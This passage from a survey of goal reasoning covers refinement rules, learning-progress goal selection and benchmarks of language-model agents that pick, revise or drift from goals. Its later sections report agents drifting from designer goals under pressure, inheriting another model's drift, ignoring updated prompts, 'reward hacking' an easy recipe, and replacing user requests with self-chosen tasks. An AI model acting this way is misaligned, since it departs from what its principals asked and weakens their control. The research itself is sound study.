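Paredes and Ruml accept that agents in such scenarios reason about goals, but deny that this needs a separate component. They suggest that larger problems may need several planners, with the actions of a high-level planner serving as goals for a lower one. The lower planner's goals are then ordinary subgoals, and the high-level objective stays fixed.

Defenders of goal reasoning doubt that designers can always specify enough in advance. Aha concedes that if someone could supply a complete function from situations to goals, the agent would only have to look up its goal. Goal reasoning is for environments where nobody can write that function and an operator isn't always available to fill the gaps. This is a good reason not to rely on a complete list of rules, but it doesn't settle the dispute, because a cost function also covers situations its designers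 never listed, and ARTUE's principles have gaps too.

A separate component has practical advantages. Powell and colleagues point out that goal-driven autonomy can work with any planner, so a designer can improve either one without rebuilding the other. Goal-driven autonomy may also need less computation. McKenney and Ruml's ship must find up to 150 plans before each step, one for each combination of five possible moves and 30 imagined worlds. Its simulated world pauses while it plans, but the underwater vehicle had to plan while its surroundings kept changing.

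Hindsight optimization also fails to account for the value of gathering information. It plans for each possible world as if the location of everything in that world were already known. If there is a fire in the linen store, the plan can be to ring the alarm at once, so the method assigns no benefit to going to look first. A goal reasoner can adopt "find out what is causing the smell" as a goal. However, this weakness belongs to one planning method, and McKenney and Ruml mention other planners that could replace it.

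The most impressive results for goal reasoning come from simulated air combat. Aha describes an agent that controls unmanned aircraft and changes its goals when, for example, a plan is about to fail or a better target appears. In 200 four-against-four battles with a system that former fighter pilots had helped design, the agent won 165 and lost 5. It also beat a simplified version of itself by 127 to 50. But the agent used a library of expert tactics and simulated each plan to predict its outcome, so its score against the pilots' system does not show how much changing goals helped. It represented its goals as preferred levels of satisfaction for a set of weighted desires, which makes it more like Paredes and Ruml's planner than ARTUE was.

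### The smallest change that lets goals change

The experiments on both sides used complicated worlds with hidden enemies and uncertain events, which made it hard to tell what goal reasoning itself adds. Cardona-Rivera, Gardone and colleagues remove these complications in *Re-examining the Planning Basis of Goal-driven Autonomy Problems* and look for the smallest change to classical planning that would let an agent's goals change while it acts.

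Cardona-Rivera and colleagues use an adventure game as their example. The player can see everything relevant, the effects of actions are certain, and nothing changes until the player does something. A classical planner could handle all of this, but the player keeps acquiring new quests. Cardona-Rivera and colleagues let the agent act while it plans, and they also drop the assumption that the goal stays the same, which was so obvious that the standard list of eight assumptions had left it out. They call the result classical goal reasoning.

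They describe changes of goal in the way STRIPS describes actions. A refinement *r* has preconditions, a list of goals to add and a list of goals to delete. Applied to the current goals *g* in state *s*, it gives:

*g*′ = (*g* \ Del(*r*)) ∪ Add(*r*), if *g* ∪ *s* contains everything in Pre(*r*)

Otherwise the goals stay the same. For the hospital robot, a designer could write a refinement with "smoke near the linen store" as its precondition and "alarm ringing" on its add list. When the robot receives the report of smoke, its goals change from {parcel in Ward 6} to {parcel in Ward 6, alarm ringing}. With the actions and costs from the original delivery problem, the lowest-cost plan from the corridor is now to ring the alarm, take the lift and unload, for a total cost of 3.

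This is the designer's single rule for smoke reports, written in planning notation. Cardona-Rivera and colleagues propose giving the agent a list of conditions to maintain, such as "no smoke in the building". When a condition is broken, the agent checks whether a refinement should change its goals. The designer or game author writes both the conditions and the refinements. The proposal defines a problem but includes no algorithm for choosing between refinements and no experiments.

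Cardona-Rivera and colleagues make the dispute with Paredes and Ruml more precise by asking whether every problem with changing goals can be turned into an ordinary planning problem. They leave the question open. In simple cases the conversion looks easy. Instead of adding a goal when smoke appears, the designer could give the robot one permanent goal: "the parcel is in Ward 6, and either there is no smoke or the alarm is ringing". A robot that replanned after the smoke report would then ring the alarm without changing its goal.

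The two versions can still produce different behaviour. In the adventure game, when the player meets a character, a refinement gives the player the goal of fetching an item for that character. The corresponding permanent goal would be "every character I have met has the item they want". A planner looking for the easiest way to achieve that could avoid meeting anyone. An agent with the refinement has no such incentive, because it has no goal concerning the character until they meet.

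## Language-model agents that choose or revise goals

In Cardona-Rivera and colleagues' adventure game, the author has to write every change of goal in advance. Researchers in developmental robotics, which takes ideas from how children learn, instead let agents set their own goals and rewarded them for getting better at achieving them. *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Colas, Karch and colleagues, 2020) calls such agents autotelic, from the Greek for "self" and "end". More recent agents use language models, programs trained on large amounts of text, which can express a new goal in ordinary words.

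### Practising what improves fastest

An autotelic agent can waste its time practising goals it has already mastered or can never reach. One remedy is to favour goals with high learning progress, which is how much the agent's success rate has changed recently. With *C*<sub>now</sub>(*g*) for the agent's chance of achieving goal *g* now and *C*<sub>before</sub>(*g*) for its chance some time ago:

progress(*g*) = |*C*<sub>now</sub>(*g*) − *C*<sub>before</sub>(*g*)|

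The agent then chooses goals in proportion to their progress. Suppose the hospital robot is learning to find its way around:

| Goal | Success before | Success now | Progress | Chance of practising it next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the pharmacy | 95% | 96% | 0.01 | 3% |
| Take the lift | 30% | 50% | 0.20 | 65% |
| Climb the ramp | 80% | 70% | 0.10 | 32% |
| Get through a locked door | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0% |

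The robot mostly practises taking the lift, where it is improving fastest. The formula counts a decline as much as an improvement, so the robot also returns to the ramp, where it is getting worse. A rule that favoured goals of medium difficulty would choose the lift too, but it could also keep choosing a goal that depends on luck. If a faulty door opens at random half the time, the robot will always succeed about half the time, and its progress will stay near zero.

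These ideas date from the 1990s, when Jürgen Schmidhuber and others began using learning progress to reward programs for improving their predictions. In 2007, Pierre-Yves Oudeyer and Frédéric Kaplan suggested rewarding gains in competence instead. Robots that learned this way acquired skills such as tool use within a few dozen hours, but the method worked only with simple sets of goals or with goals that experts had sorted into groups.

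In *MAGELLAN*, Gaven, Carta and colleagues (2025) used learning progress, the change in an agent's chance of success over time, to choose goals for a small language model. The model had 25,000 goals in a text game called Little-Zoo, each combining an instruction, such as "grow lion", with a set of available objects. About 80% of the goals were impossible, for example because there was no water to grow the plants that feed the animals. Testing the agent regularly on every goal would have taken too long, so a second copy of the language model learned to predict the agent's chance of success. It could apply what it learned from one goal to others with a similar meaning.

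The agent reached a success rate of at least 90% in every category of possible goal. No other method in the comparison did so without help from experts. A method that used expert groupings learned faster, because the experts had put all the impossible goals in a separate group.

This agent selects its goals from 25,000 that Gaven and colleagues supplied. They also decided to reward progress, so the regress objection to motivations applies here too. Colas and colleagues found that most autotelic agents started with predefined goals or ways of measuring success. One exception, IMAGINE, formed new goals by recombining parts of sentences it had learned. Such an agent that knew "fetch the parcel" and "weigh the samples" could come up with "weigh the parcel".

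### Four sources of a language-model agent's goals

A language-model agent combines a language model with software that lets it act, for example by opening web pages, running code or steering a robot. If such an agent controlled the hospital robot, its goals could come from four sources:

- **The user's request.** The pharmacist asks the robot to take a parcel to Ward 6.
- **The designer's prompt.** The hospital's engineers write standing instructions that the model reads before any request, such as "put patients' safety first".
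- **Dispositions from training.** The model may tend to help people in danger even if the engineers never mention safety.
- **Events during the task.** The smoke report arrives. Events also include the robot's own earlier actions, because a record of them remains in the text the model reads.

These sources can work together. If the robot rings the alarm, the engineers can't tell from its behaviour whether their instruction was necessary or training would have been enough. They could find out by deleting the instruction and sending the same smoke report again. Akinrele, Penchala and colleagues (2026) conclude in *A Taxonomy of Cognitive Capability Gaps in Generative and Agentic AI* that most current systems still get their goals from prompts, predefined objectives or reward functions.

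### An agent that writes its own tasks

In *LLM Agents Beyond Utility*, Nachkov, Wang and Van Gool (2025) added a step to an ordinary language-model agent, which reads a request, plans, writes and runs code, looks at the result and continues until it has finished. The new agent first writes down the task it is going to attempt. If the user hasn't asked for anything, it proposes its own task. Otherwise, it may refine, modify or replace the user's request.

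The agent's short-term memory is a complete record of the current run, which it loses when the run ends. Its long-term memory is a file in which it can leave notes for later runs. It often proposed a task again when it had not noted that the task was finished, or had written down the result but not the task. Its choices were most varied when the researchers encouraged it to record each task together with what it had done and the outcome.

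Cohen and Levesque's rule lets an agent drop a goal it believes it has achieved, but this agent kept such beliefs, and users' advice, between runs only if it had written them down. For example, when a user asked for more novel tasks, the agent adjusted its next choice but didn't save the advice and soon lost it.

When the agent chose its own tasks, it wrote a calculator, a password generator, a temperature converter, and programs to check for leap years, prime numbers and palindromes. Nachkov and colleagues point out that these are common exercises in the text that language models learn from. This plausibly explains the choices, but they did not test it by comparing models with different training. The agent explored the files around it only if the designer's prompt encouraged it to, and then it often read the same files repeatedly. The agent used a small model, and the researchers described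 its behaviour without counting how often each kind of task occurred, so the results are a poor guide to what larger models would choose.

The agents in *Autonomous Question Formation for Large Language Model–Driven AI Systems* (Su, 2026) need to eat, which gives them a practical reason to choose one task over another. Each agent forms a question about its situation and turns it into a task. An observation, such as smoke, can prompt a question if it differs from its normal value by more than a set tolerance. This resembles the discrepancy cycle in goal-driven autonomy, but the agent uses a language model to decide how to respond instead of looking up an expert's rule.

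Su prompted some agents to consider only their own condition, others to consider their surroundings too, and a third group to consider other agents as well. Including the surroundings significantly reduced how often agents went without food, and including other agents reduced it again, by more than 60% over 20 simulated days. Broader prompts therefore led to more useful tasks, but every task served an objective Su had set, which the paper summarises as "living better".

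### Do language models choose goals as people do?

Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, compared language models with 175 people who had played an alchemy game. In each round, the player chooses one of six potions, then selects two or four ingredients in order and finds out whether the recipe is right. Some recipes contain clues to others. After some practice, players have 144 rounds of free choice among the potions. They are then tested on all six potions and on two new ones whose recipes they can infer. Nobody told the participants about the test beforehand or paid them extra for learning recipes, so any effort to learn was largely their own choice.

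GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Qwen3 32B and Centaur each played a text version 50 times. Centaur's developers had trained it on psychology experiments to predict human behaviour.

| Measure | Average for people | How the models compared |
|---|---|---|
| Correct recipes during free choice | 40% | Gemini, GPT-5 and Qwen higher; Claude and Centaur lower |
| Correct recipes in the test (six original potions) | 64% | Gemini almost perfect; most others lower |
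| Choices of easier, two-ingredient potions | 61% | Gemini and Centaur similar on average; others higher |
| Choices of the same potion as in the last round | 54% | Gemini close; Centaur lower; others higher |
| Variety of choices | 1.67 | Most lower, including Gemini |
| Repeated cycles through all six potions | 2.0 | Only Gemini showed this pattern |

Entropy measures the variety of a player's choices. If *p*ᵢ is the share of rounds in which the player chose potion *i*, entropy is −Σ *p*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ. People came close to the maximum of ln 6, or about 1.79, which a player reaches by choosing all six potions equally often.

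GPT-5 and Qwen tended to find an easy recipe and keep using it. They succeeded more often than people during free choice but did much worse in the test. Molinaro and colleagues call this "reward hacking". That seems harsh, since a player who thought the aim was to brew as many potions as possible would reasonably do the same. The results are better evidence that, without an assigned goal, people are generally inclined to try to learn all the recipes and most of the models are not.

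People also differed from one another much more than repeated runs of the same model did. Most models preferred potions near the top of the list, though GPT-5 showed no such bias and Qwen preferred later ones. The choices of the biased models therefore depended partly on the order in which the researchers had listed the potions, which is irrelevant to a potion's merits.

Asking models to reason step by step improved their success rates but didn't make their choices much more like people's. Asking them to act like the students in the original study had little effect. The conclusions held when the researchers replaced potions with acrobatic moves or invented words, and when a newer model, GPT-5.4, played the same on-screen game as the people. The main comparison used models older than the best now available, and GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning. Gemini was close to people on several measures,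 which suggests that the gap varies between models.

### When the user changes the request

Choosing a first goal is only part of the problem, because people often change their minds while an agent is working. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *DYNAREV*, test how well agents follow such changes on the web. Suppose a user asks for a daytime flight from New York to Los Angeles. DynaRev includes three kinds of revision:

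| Revision | Example | Effect on the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Additive | "Only consider nonstop flights" | Adds a requirement |
| Unconditional override | "Choose an overnight flight instead" | Replaces a requirement |
| Conditional override | "Overnight is fine if daytime flights cost over $150 more" | Replaces a requirement only if the condition holds |

In Shapiro and colleagues' terms, an additive revision rules out some of the futures the agent wanted, and an unconditional override replaces one request with another. With a conditional override, an agent booking a flight has to look up prices to find out which flights are acceptable.

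In DynaRev, a language model monitors the agent's progress and triggers the revision when the agent reaches a milestone, a stage that any successful attempt must go through. For the flight, this could be seeing the first search results. Agents take different routes through a website, so a revision sent after a fixed number of steps would reach some of them before they had done much and others when they had nearly finished.

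Zhang and colleagues tested five models on 181 tasks, with an average of about seven requirements each and a limit of 100 steps:

| Model | Average share of requirements met | Tasks with every requirement met | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.8-Flash | 73.5% | 42.5% | 33.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 69.8% | 43.1% | 43.0 |
| Claude-Opus-5-5 | 68.1% | 36.5% | 43.8 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 60.4% | 39.2% | 50.9 |
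| GPT-6.1-Sol | 59.8% | 28.2% | 24.9 |

Each of the five models made a suitable immediate change after 67% to 69% of revisions, but this didn't guarantee they would satisfy the revised requirement. Gemini met 72.0% of the revised requirements when it made such a change and 69.6% when it did not. In one case, an agent correctly worked out that a cheaper option had become acceptable, then chose a more expensive one.

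The scores reflect both goal revision and the difficulty the tasks would have even if the user never changed anything. To estimate the effect of revision, Zhang and colleagues compared giving the requirements of 30 additive tasks gradually with giving them all at the start. Across the five models, gradual delivery improved the result in 32% of cases, worsened it in 28% and made no difference in 40%. Much of the shortfall on additive tasks therefore probably comes from the difficulty of using the web. The comparison did not include overrides, where the agent has to stop pursuing an earlier request.

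The researchers also tested several ways of handling a revision with DeepSeek on a subset of tasks. Combining all the user's messages into one up-to-date instruction raised the average share of requirements met from 64.7% to 71.8% and reduced the number of steps. Clearing the agent's record of its earlier actions barely changed that share, while restarting the browser lowered it to 58.6%. The combined instruction probably helped because the model no longer had to work out which earlier requirements still applied. Shapiro and Brewka's agent similarly recalculates its goals from a record of requests.

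One weakness of the benchmark is that DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash also helped construct the tasks, determined when agents had reached a milestone and graded the results. This may have biased the results towards that model's way of working.

### New local goals under a fixed instruction

In DynaRev, the user changes the goal. In Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *NavHarness*, the user's instruction stays the same and the agent revises the smaller goals it sets along the way. The agent has to follow a description of a route using a camera. One part of the system, the Goal Agent, sets a local goal *g* and a question *q* for checking whether the agent has achieved it:

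(*g*, *q*) = *G*(*x*, *o*, *c*)

Here *x* is the user's instruction, *o* is the current view and *c* is a record of what has happened so far. A second part chooses the movements, and a third, the Verify Agent, answers the question after each step.

Suppose the local goal is to reach a yellow chair and turn left, but the robot comes to an unexpected staircase. The Goal Agent replaces that goal with returning to the corridor and records which part of the route is unfinished. The checking question prevents the robot from moving on too early. For example, if the robot should see both a green sofa and a doorway after a turn, seeing only the sofa does not count as success.

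These local goals are subgoals, because the robot adopts them only to complete the user's route. A new observation changes the robot's next subgoal but not its final destination. Planners have long replanned this way, but NavHarness needs no list of actions and their effects, because a language model proposes each subgoal from the scene in front of the robot.

With GPT-6-Astra as its language model, NavHarness reached the destination on 79.0% of one set of simulated routes and 82.5% of another. Codex CLI, a general-purpose agent using the same model, reached it on 74.0% and 76.3%. Each set had only about 100 routes, so chance could account for some of the difference, but NavHarness also improved the results of two weaker models by about four percentage points each. On a four-legged robot, NavHarness succeeded in 20 of 24 trials. Shi and colleagues did not test the effects of goal setting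 and goal checking separately, so the improvement might come mainly from the checks.

### Drifting away from an assigned goal

An agent's behaviour can also move away from its goal when nobody has asked for a change. In *Technical Report*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) call this goal drift and measure it in a simulated stock market. The designer's prompt makes the agent a portfolio manager and gives it a goal, such as minimising the carbon emissions of the companies it invests in. The agent then receives news and emails that favour a competing goal, such as profit, but do not directly tell it to change its goal. For example, a pension fund might complain about poor returns.

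To calculate drift, the researchers compare the agent's investments with those it makes without this pressure. If it normally puts 80% of its budget into suitable stocks but only 60% under pressure, its drift score is 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2. When the prompt only stated the goal, the four models scored between 0.51 and 0.93 if the goal was profit, and between 0.25 and 0.37 if it was low emissions. Adding an explicit reminder to pursue only the assigned goal greatly reduced drift.

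The agents had more difficulty returning to an earlier goal. In another test, the prompt told them to pursue profit for a while so that they could cut emissions later. The longer they pursued profit, the more they tended to drift afterwards. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps, whereas Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks in 240 runs. Agents were generally worse at selling unsuitable stocks they already owned than at avoiding buying new ones.

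This resembles Sloman's suggestion that a means can become an end when an agent loses its reason for adopting it, except that these agents still had the reason, because the designer's prompt was in the text they were reading. Arike and colleagues tested whether the agents drifted because the prompt was too far back in that text. They replaced the profit-seeking phase with meaningless text of the same length, and most agents drifted much less. When they instead replaced the agent's own replies with nonsense, drift increased with the number of nonsense replies. This suggests that the agents were copying the pattern of their earlier behaviour, though most of the correlations supporting this explanation were not statistically significant.

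Newer models resist the original pressure much better. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, found that every model they tested except GPT-4o mini kept almost perfectly to its goal for 30 steps. They then had the newer models take over from GPT-4o mini after it had drifted. Several continued to drift, and only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the assigned goal. For this test, the researchers used a score based on what the agent currently owns, so that it can recover from earlier mistakes:

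drift = 0.5 − 0.5 × (suitable stocks − unsuitable stocks) / total budget

An agent with $80 in suitable stocks and $20 in unsuitable ones has a drift score of 0.2. It can reduce this to 0 by selling the unsuitable stocks and moving the money into suitable ones.

Some of the measured drift may be misunderstanding. GPT-5-mini followed the goal imperfectly under a vaguer prompt, but consistently when the prompt stated that the budget included stocks the agent already owned. A high drift score can therefore mean that the agent misunderstood the goal while still trying to achieve it.

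### Tracing a goal to its source

Menon and colleagues also gave agents conflicting instructions. The designer's prompt told them to maximise profit, and a user's message then told them to minimise emissions. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini followed the designer in all ten runs, while Gemini 2.5 Flash and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently followed the user. The models received the same instructions, so the difference most likely comes from their training. Following the designer in this test did not reliably predict resistance to drift. Qwen3-235B followed the designer more often than any model except the two GPT models, but readily inherited drift from GPT-4o mini.

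In another test, the researchers changed the designer's goal from profit to low emissions after 15 steps, without announcing the change. The GPT and Gemini models switched at once, and a version of Claude that reasons before acting usually switched. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude kept pursuing profit, following the record of their own actions rather than the new prompt.

The experiments on language-model agents differ in which sources they vary and which they leave mixed together:

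| Study | Sources that varied | What the study cannot separate |
|---|---|---|
| Nachkov and colleagues | User's requests; designer's prompt | The prompt's call for curiosity from habits acquired in training |
| Su | Designer's prompt and the events it covers | The effect of new information from the prompt's hint that it matters |
| Molinaro and colleagues | Training, by comparing models; designer's prompt | A lasting preference from the effect of finding an easy recipe early |
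| Zhang and colleagues | User's requests; training, by comparing models | Trouble with a revision from trouble with the website |
| Shi and colleagues | Designer's framework; training, by comparing models | The response to an event from the prompts that tell the agent how to respond |
| Arike and colleagues | Designer's prompt; events | A model's own preferences from the persuasiveness of particular messages |
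| Menon and colleagues | All four | Which part of training makes models differ |

Training is the hardest source of an agent's goals to isolate. A researcher can delete a sentence from a prompt and rerun the experiment, but removing a disposition means training another model. Comparing existing models is easier, but they differ in many ways at once. Arike and colleagues tested only goals given in the prompt, and they recommend studying whether goals acquired in training drift in the same way.

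Menon and colleagues' hospital experiment shows why the source of a goal matters when judging drift. The designer's prompt told the agent to put insured patients ahead of uninsured ones in an emergency department. The administration sent messages urging it to treat the most severely ill first. Critical patients had a 20% chance of dying at each step. Most of the newer models kept to the insurance rule, so they received low drift scores. An agent that put a dying, uninsured patient first would have received a higher score, even if it did so because its training had disposed it to save lives.
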